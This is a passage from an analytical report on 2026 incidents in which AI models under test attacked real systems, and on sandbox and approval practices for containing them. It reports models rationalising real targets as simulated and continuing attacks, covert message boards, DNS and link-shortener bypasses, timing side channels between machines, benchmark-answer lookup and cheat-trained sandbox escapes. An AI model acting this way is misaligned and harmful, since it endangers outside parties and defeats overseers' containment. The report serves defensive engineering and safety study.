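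Turning off the filters and leaving the network open at the same time is harder to defend, because a closed network matters more when the filters are off. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and wrote that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" with the filters also off. Anthropic similarly says that testing a model without its usual safeguards is safe only if the environment is properly contained.

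The realism argument also does not justify what happened at Irregular. Anthropic and OpenAI had told their models they were offline, so the open connection was never part of the intended test. It probably made the results less realistic, because the models were acting on a false description of their surroundings. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Either Irregular believes it can still run useful tests, or it has accepted less realistic ones for now.

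Evaluators already accept many departures from realism. Zero Energy had no human defenders, real users or cloud services, yet AISI still considers its results informative. Giving a model more access can also make a measurement worse, as with Kimi K3, whose score no longer reflected its ability to solve the problems. For each test, it is therefore useful to ask which online resources an attacker would need, and whether an agent can have those without being able to contact strangers. OpenAI notes that the unsanctioned actions GPT-5.6 Sol took in AISI's test were not required to complete the task, so blocking them would have taken little away from the test.

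### Operational or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic pointed out that its models had used an open path rather than breaking out of anything. The models had also received false information about the internet, which "arguably reasonably" led them to treat real systems as simulated.

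At the end of August, Anthropic still blamed poor operational security, but it now also identified two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to preserve a preferred belief. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic was now also considering AISI's incident, in which the internet access was deliberate, so a mistaken claim that the models were offline could not explain what happened.

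Much of the evidence for the later view was already in the July account. Before publishing its package, Mythos 5 reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs, but that did not make it stop in any of them. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, thezvi stresses this point in a heading about the first incident. The false prompt explains why the models began attacking real systems, but it does not adequately explain why they continued after recognising that the systems were real.

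The operational failure still mattered, because a closed network would have kept all of the attacks at Irregular from reaching outsiders. Anthropic says it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. From April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It admits that this work missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". Its models were therefore under weaker controls at a partner's site than they would have been on its own clusters.

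The Next Web reports that Anthropic's later assessment still identified both alignment problems but found that the models were always trying to solve their assigned exercises. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' goals but less so about containment, since an agent pursuing only its assigned task can still attack a stranger's computer to complete it.

Which explanation is right affects what engineers can safely do. If the false prompt had been the whole problem, an engineer could open a network to repair a test, tell the agent which systems were real, and expect it to leave them alone. If models also explain away warnings or disregard likely harm, an accurate prompt will not make it safe to give the agent broad network access during a repair.

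Anthropic suspects that faulty training tasks contributed to the alignment problems, because tasks that a model can complete only by cheating may teach it to cheat elsewhere. By spring 2026 the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. To test its suspicion, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in those simulations, so the experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour but does not prove that it caused the real attacks.

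## Practices that let engineers debug without opening the environment

Engineers cannot rely on a prompt to keep an agent in bounds, so it is safer to find the fault while no agent is running and then grant only the access the task turns out to need. Server administrators developed most of the techniques for this long before anyone tested AI agents. AI companies and AISI adopted some of them in 2026, mostly after the summer's incidents, and have published a few figures on the results.

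### Finding out what the sandbox blocked

A good error message identifies who requested access, what they requested and which rule blocked it. "Connection failed" could mean a mistyped address, a website that is down or a blocked request. "Rule 14 blocked the agent's container from connecting to files.example.org" leaves an engineer much less to guess. Many access-denied messages in Amazon's cloud service now include the type of policy responsible. An administrator can then tell whether nobody granted the permission or somebody deliberately banned the action, and should ask about a ban before lifting it.

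The best evidence that such details help comes from Shen and colleagues' two experiments, in which insecure repairs almost disappeared, though the participants were repairing ordinary servers. In an AI test, the agent may also read the message and learn from a precise one how its sandbox works. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, a 2020 book by Google engineers, suggests giving more detailed refusals to more trusted people and programs. A sandbox could give the agent a plain refusal with a reference number, which the engineer could look up in a log that the agent cannot read.

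That log should record every refused action, with its time, container, destination and the rule that blocked it. An engineer with 37 failed tests can then sort the refusals by destination instead of reading 37 transcripts. If 30 refusals involve the same host, one narrow repair will probably fix most of the failures. But a program usually stops at its first refusal, so the log won't include any other hosts it would have tried.

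### Recording instead of refusing

A record-only mode lets an action proceed and logs that the rule would have blocked it. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has such a mode, called permissive. An administrator can apply it to the whole machine, or to one category of program while SELinux keeps enforcing its rules on everything else. To debug a blocked download, an engineer would switch only the network rule to record-only. The log from one run then lists all the hosts the installation needs.

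Software can also turn these records into a policy. audit2allow, a companion program to SELinux, converts recorded refusals into rules that would permit the same actions. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer drafts a policy from up to 90 days of logged activity. Both save a lot of work and are a good answer to Saltzer and Schroeder's worry that people have to translate what they want into an unfamiliar language.

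Policies made this way tend to allow too much, because the tools record what a program did, not whether it needed to. If an installer reports usage statistics to its maker, the new policy will permit that. Record-only mode can make this worse, because a program that would have stopped when refused a folder may instead open every file in it, and each file adds to the list. SELinux's rules also apply to labels that many files share, so permitting access to one file may permit access to hundreds. The manual for audit2allow tells users to check its output for security threats before adopting it. Generated policies can also leave things out. Amazon's tool does not identify individual operations on stored files, for instance, so someone has to add those by hand.

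An agent's behaviour is an even worse guide to what its task needs than an ordinary program's. Suppose a task requires two hosts, and in 2% of runs the agent also tries one it doesn't need, a different one each time. A policy generated from 500 runs would allow the two necessary hosts and about ten others. Watching an agent for longer makes the policy more complete, as it does with an ordinary program, but it also adds more access that the task doesn't need. A policy generated from OpenAI's runs in the spring could have allowed leaving messages on the package mirror as normal use.

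Record-only mode is also dangerous while a capable agent is running, since for the agent it is the same as an open network.

### Reproducing the fault without the agent

The engineer can avoid both problems by reproducing the failure in a copy of the sandbox with no model and no working credentials. A short script reruns the commands that failed. If the fault reappears, the engineer can loosen the copy's rules one at a time and watch what the harmless script does. Dummy credentials that work only on a practice service can replace real ones. Some benchmarks come with a reference solution, which makes a good script because it uses only what the task needs.

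Some faults appear only when an agent is running, perhaps because it runs commands in an unusual order. The engineer can often replay the recorded commands from a failed run, after checking that none is an attack. If the replay doesn't reproduce the fault, using an older model is safer than using the one under test, since OpenAI found that its earlier models generally stopped when they met a sandbox's limits.

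Engineers can reproduce faults that appear only under heavy load by running many scripts in a copy of the environment. If a package mirror fails only when a thousand runs request packages at once, one script won't reveal the fault, but a thousand scripts can, without putting a model near an open network. Advocates of testing in production would object that a copy never behaves quite like the original, and this objection is stronger for faults in outside services that nobody can copy.

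### Granting access in stages

Once the engineer knows what access the task needs, somebody may have to grant it. Staged privilege means granting access in steps, each with its own conditions, and withdrawing it when the step ends. Because the environment starts closed, somebody has to decide on each opening and can explain why they allowed it.

Every exception needs a specific reason. "Network broken" would justify almost any change, but "the build step needs version 2.1 of this package from this host" describes a permission narrow enough to check. A written reason also helps investigators find out later why someone widened access.

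A second person should then approve the request. Google's book warns that engineers may find it hard to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or somebody standing over their desk. It suggests letting approvers raise a doubtful request with a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a sample of approvals. Approvers also need to see what the change would do. A busy colleague might approve replacing a host name with an asterisk without looking closely, since it changes one line of a file, but would probably pause if the request were described as "this lets 100 tasks contact any website."

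Access should end automatically, because even a few forgotten grants can make up most of those in force. An event, such as the completion of a build, is a better endpoint than a date, since engineers who have to guess a date usually choose one later than they need. A request to renew an exception should include the log of what the task used. If the task contacted only two of the thousands of hosts it could have reached, the renewal can cover just those two.

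### Emergency access

Strict rules can block urgent work when the approver is asleep or the approval system has broken down. Emergency access, often called break-glass access, lets someone exceed their normal permissions for a limited time, with a record of what they did. Google's book describes mechanisms that bypass the authorisation system completely, for circumstances that nobody foresaw. It recommends restricting them to very few people, normally the team responsible for keeping the service running, and monitoring every use closely. The team should also test the mechanism regularly to make sure it works.

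Google's engineers wrote for live services, where an outage harms users every minute it lasts. Few failures in an AI evaluation are that urgent. Keeping the sandbox closed may delay a result or a release, but nobody outside the company loses anything. Real emergencies in testing, such as the failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown on 20 September, call for giving the agent less access and the people watching it more. Emergency access should let a responder enter the environment, stop the run and preserve the evidence, but it should never allow anyone to connect the agent to the internet.

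Someone other than the person who used the emergency access should review it within a day or two. The reviewer should find out whether the case was urgent, whether the person has given up the extra permissions, and which missing permission made the emergency access necessary.

### One blocked download from start to finish

In this example, an engineer's overnight evaluation of 40 runs failed because the sandbox blocked the download of a package that is not on the internal mirror. A colleague is waiting for the results. The times below are illustrative.

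| Stage | What the engineer does | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | Sorts the refused connections by destination | All 40 runs stopped at the same host | 5 |
| Reproduce | Runs the installation command in a copy with no agent and no credentials | The same refusal | 10 |
| Record | Switches the copy's network rule to record-only | The installer contacts three hosts | 5 |
| Narrow | Blocks each host in turn and tries again | Two are necessary, and the third collects usage statistics | 10 |
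| Request | Asks to download from two hosts while building the container image | A colleague approves, and the access ends with the build | 15 |
| Build | Installs the package into the image and notes its exact version | The exception closes | 10 |
| Check | Tests the image in the closed sandbox | The package loads, and outside connections fail | 5 |

The sequence takes an hour, compared with perhaps two minutes to turn off network filtering. The agent never gets a connection, because the network is open only during the build, before the agent starts. The build still exposes the company to the package's installation code, which is one reason to keep credentials out of the copy and to record the version. Every later run that uses the image will have the package, so there is no exception to renew or forget.

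If the task includes installing software, the engineer cannot put the package in the image beforehand, and the agent needs some connection while it works. The engineer should either add the package to the mirror or allow downloads from those two hosts and block uploads. The approver has more to consider in this case, including whether the hosts also hold the benchmark's answers.

The sequence never reaches emergency access. The waiting colleague might reasonably ask for it because of a deadline, but an hour's delay harms no one outside.

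### Checking the sandbox before each run

The final check matters most when the people in charge are wrong about the environment, as Anthropic and Irregular were. A useful check includes an attempt to get out of the sandbox by each possible route.

| Test from inside the sandbox | Access it would probably have revealed |
|---|---|
| Open a public website | The open connection in Irregular's environments |
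| Look up the name of an outside site | The gap that OpenAI's agent used on 20 September |
| Search the permitted sites for the benchmark's answers | The answers that Kimi K3 found on GitHub |
| Leave a file on the mirror and read it from another sandbox | The message board that OpenAI's agents built |

Someone who ran only the first test in September would have concluded that OpenAI's sandbox was closed, because it blocked direct connections. None of the four tests would have found the unknown flaw in OpenAI's rebuilt mirror. At AISI, the tests would only have confirmed that the internet was open, which everyone already knew.

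Testing the connection is also more dependable than searching transcripts afterwards. Anthropic used an AI agent for its July search because it had so many transcripts and wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and staff found them in August only because they were assembling transcripts for METR.

The result of a check goes out of date as soon as an engineer changes the network settings. The simplest safeguard is software that blocks a run unless the current configuration has just passed the check. This software is another restriction that can block runs by mistake, so engineers will sometimes be tempted to switch it off. The record of who may do that should be managed as carefully as the network settings.

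### Anthropic's practices for its partners

By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, a hacking evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

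If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. Permission depends on this ability as well as on the reason for access. Evaluators should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout, using a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and can end it.

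Before testing begins, evaluators should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. If it succeeds, the model must stop and report it. People should supervise the attempt closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second sandbox. This exercise could find some flaws that a fixed list of tests would miss.

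Evaluators should also confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it. This also helps engineers, because once they know a task can be solved inside the closed sandbox, a low score is no longer a reason to suspect the network. The most difficult tasks are harder to check. A benchmark limited to problems that models have already solved would miss new abilities, but a problem that no model has solved may have no known solution. Human experts could solve some of these problems in advance, at considerable expense.

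Anthropic also recommends that prompts give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing the environment with "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a setting is wrong or an engineer opens the network halfway through a project. In either case the description would be false, and the model may conclude that everything it sees is simulated.

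Anthropic has resumed outside hacking evaluations with these practices in place, and says it follows them internally. It has not published an audit of its partners, so the number that run the check every time is unknown. Several of the practices are worded as recommendations.

Anthropic ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The monitors found no case of a model breaking through to forbidden outside resources where the company's sandbox software was in use. They did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This is moderately encouraging, but it is the company's own finding, and the earlier search had missed transcripts. Anthropic also added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It has given no figures for how often the classifier catches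 real attempts or stops harmless work. It was still building a control to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than these.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour, including Claude's use of link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A rule that checks only the address an agent requests may miss where the link leads. Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on the day Anthropic's report came out. That goes further than its August practices, which had allowed exceptions.

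### The April freeze

Months before any of the incidents became public, Anthropic tried a more drastic remedy on its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. It had discovered that a fraction of its training runs were accidentally using the model's private reasoning as training material, which it tries to avoid because models might learn to hide what they think. It traced the error to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by "messy code accumulating over time".

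In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for roughly a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while each environment's creators tested and fixed it. Environments now had to follow an agreed specification, and every repaired one needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including tasks a model could cheat on, broken tasks and misconfigurations, and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

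Of the 2026 measures, recertification comes closest to fixing drift. Checking environments while people keep editing them is slow, because a later repair can undo a completed check. Recertification also requires the owner of an environment to show that it is sound, instead of requiring others to show that it is dangerous, as is usual.

The 10% figure shows that the search found plenty to fix, but it can't be used to measure how much access engineers had loosened, because Anthropic did not publish separate numbers for cheating, broken tasks and misconfigurations. Anthropic also did not say how many environments failed a later inspection, which would be the best measure of whether the repairs lasted. At the end of August, it was still tightening the new process's rules for dismissing a warning, because reviewers had wrongly dismissed some.

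The freeze was also too narrow, because it covered only training and the incidents happened in evaluations. Teams that recertify one set of environments may start to trust related ones that nobody has examined.

### OpenAI's restart and its offline web

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped much of its research after the Hugging Face attack. It paused runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then considered each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

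OpenAI is applying staged privilege on a large scale by reopening workloads one at a time, which lets engineers check what each one needs. Reopening everything at once would have restored every permission, including those that no current task used. The new rules require stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. In direct response to what had happened with the mirror, it designed the network so that taking over one workload or supporting service is not enough for an agent to reach the internet. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, and in mid-August it had yet to move many workloads for its most capable models. It has not published the number of workloads for which engineers requested internet access or the number that lost it.

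In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further in principle, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a frontier model. It describes its guidelines as initial and full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. Writing a safety case would at least force someone to list the access a run depends on. But OpenAI's safety case for the 20 September run rested on a false assumption about internet access, so the assumptions behind a safety case need fresh checks as much as those behind a sandbox.

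In October, OpenAI ended live internet access for all training of its most advanced models. Constantin reports that the models now search and browse a cached copy of the web, and that OpenAI intends to keep the rule until better safeguards exist. With a cached copy, an agent can practise research but can't post on a stranger's website. Full isolation is not yet possible because the tests need some outside connections to run and to let people watch them.

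A cached copy is not sufficient protection alone. According to IANS, the agent that found the gap in name lookup was already using one. When a page is missing, an engineer should add it to the copy, even though this takes longer than allowing one live site. Testers must also use the cached copy to check that a task is solvable, since a task that is easy on the live web may be impossible if the copy lacks one crucial page.

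OpenAI tested the new arrangement by having teams of its strongest models attack it. According to Constantin, the models used hundreds of billions of tokens. Some agents combined several bugs to escape small virtual machines. Others passed hidden signals between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and added monitoring for the hidden signals. It said the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about.

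The exercise is good evidence that such testing finds real weaknesses. It is less certain how well the repaired environment holds, because a search that finds many flaws may miss others. The exercise also tested the barriers as built, so it doesn't show whether staff will open them when a training run fails.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A faster halt does not help if staff are unsure whether to order it, as they were on 20 September.

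### AISI's rule that access needs a reason

After the incident in July, AISI wrote that testers would have to actively justify internet access, which its hacking tests had previously included by default. It also promised finer controls for its simulated networks, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and additional checks that the intended route to a solution works.

In August, most of this was still only planned. AISI said it was building the network controls and introducing the monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that by 23 October, deliberately enabled internet access was no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI has not published how many access requests it has received since then, or how many it refused.

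A requirement to justify access would have addressed AISI's mistake, which was to keep relying on a judgment about earlier models. It works only if the justification expires. If a tester wrote "agents need to download tools" in August and colleagues copied the sentence into every later request, each form would be complete but nobody would have reconsidered the risk. A new model should therefore require a new justification, even if nothing else in the test has changed.

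### Delay

Published figures support OpenAI's complaint of great cost and delay. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks in the summer, and training of its most capable models for 11 days from 20 September. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity being monitored. For Anthropic, the burden included the month-long freeze and moving engineers to security work.

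Most of these losses came from stopping and rebuilding systems that were already running. Narrow repairs made along the way would cause less disruption at any one time, but the extra work recurs. Suppose a narrow repair takes an hour longer than a broad one, and an incident like September's leaves 100 people idle for eight working days of eight hours, a loss of 6,400 hours. Narrow repairs would then save time overall if more than one broad repair in 6,400 led to such a pause.

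Nobody knows the true rate, and it must vary greatly between a low-risk test and a hacking evaluation. The people affected would also find other work to do, so the pause would waste less time than the calculation implies. The calculation also leaves out harm to third parties, and preventing that harm is the main reason for containment. It seems reasonable to accept the extra hour for agents that can attack networks, and to be less strict with a weak model that sorts invoices in a disposable sandbox.

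Teams can also make the safe route faster, since far fewer people would look for another one if it took five minutes. In the download example, a script could do the recording and narrowing, and a well-stocked mirror would make most requests unnecessary.

### Lost realism

A cached web lets a model search and read pages, which partly answers AISI's and Irregular's argument that realistic tests need the internet. It cannot reproduce a live login, a site that changes during the test or a conversation with a person. If a test depends on one of these, the testers can build a simulated version, as AISI does with whole company networks, or report that the test did not measure the model's ability to handle it.

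Testers can also measure how much restricting web access affects results. A team could run the same 50 tasks with the cached web and with supervised, download-only access to the live one, using a model it already knows to be weak at hacking. If the model solves 31 tasks offline and 32 online, realism is a weak reason to open the environment for that benchmark. If it solves 15 offline and 32 online, the testers should find out which resources made the difference and copy them into the cache. The result might not carry over to a stronger model, which could make better use of the live web.

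### Approval fatigue and routine emergencies

A second approver adds little protection if both people have stopped reading. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, so two people in that state reviewing the same request independently would together catch just under 10%. Specialists seem to have the same problem, since Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings about training environments.

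The best remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Packages built into an image need no approval. A team can also approve one narrow type of request in advance, such as downloads from a known registry during a build, and have software check that each request qualifies. People would then review only the unusual requests. Automatic reviewers can help with these too, though Anthropic's classifier still missed about one in nine of the same dangerous commands, which is a high rate if the network behind it is open.

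Emergency access can become routine for a similar reason. If the normal route takes two days and the emergency route takes two minutes, people will use the emergency route for ordinary problems. The log then fills up, and the later review becomes a formality. Suppose a team uses emergency access 30 times in a month, 24 of them to get a missing package. The team should fix its package mirror. If it tightened the emergency rules instead, engineers would still need those packages and might keep a private copy of an administrator's password. That would be worse than overusing the emergency route because no one would see the password being used.
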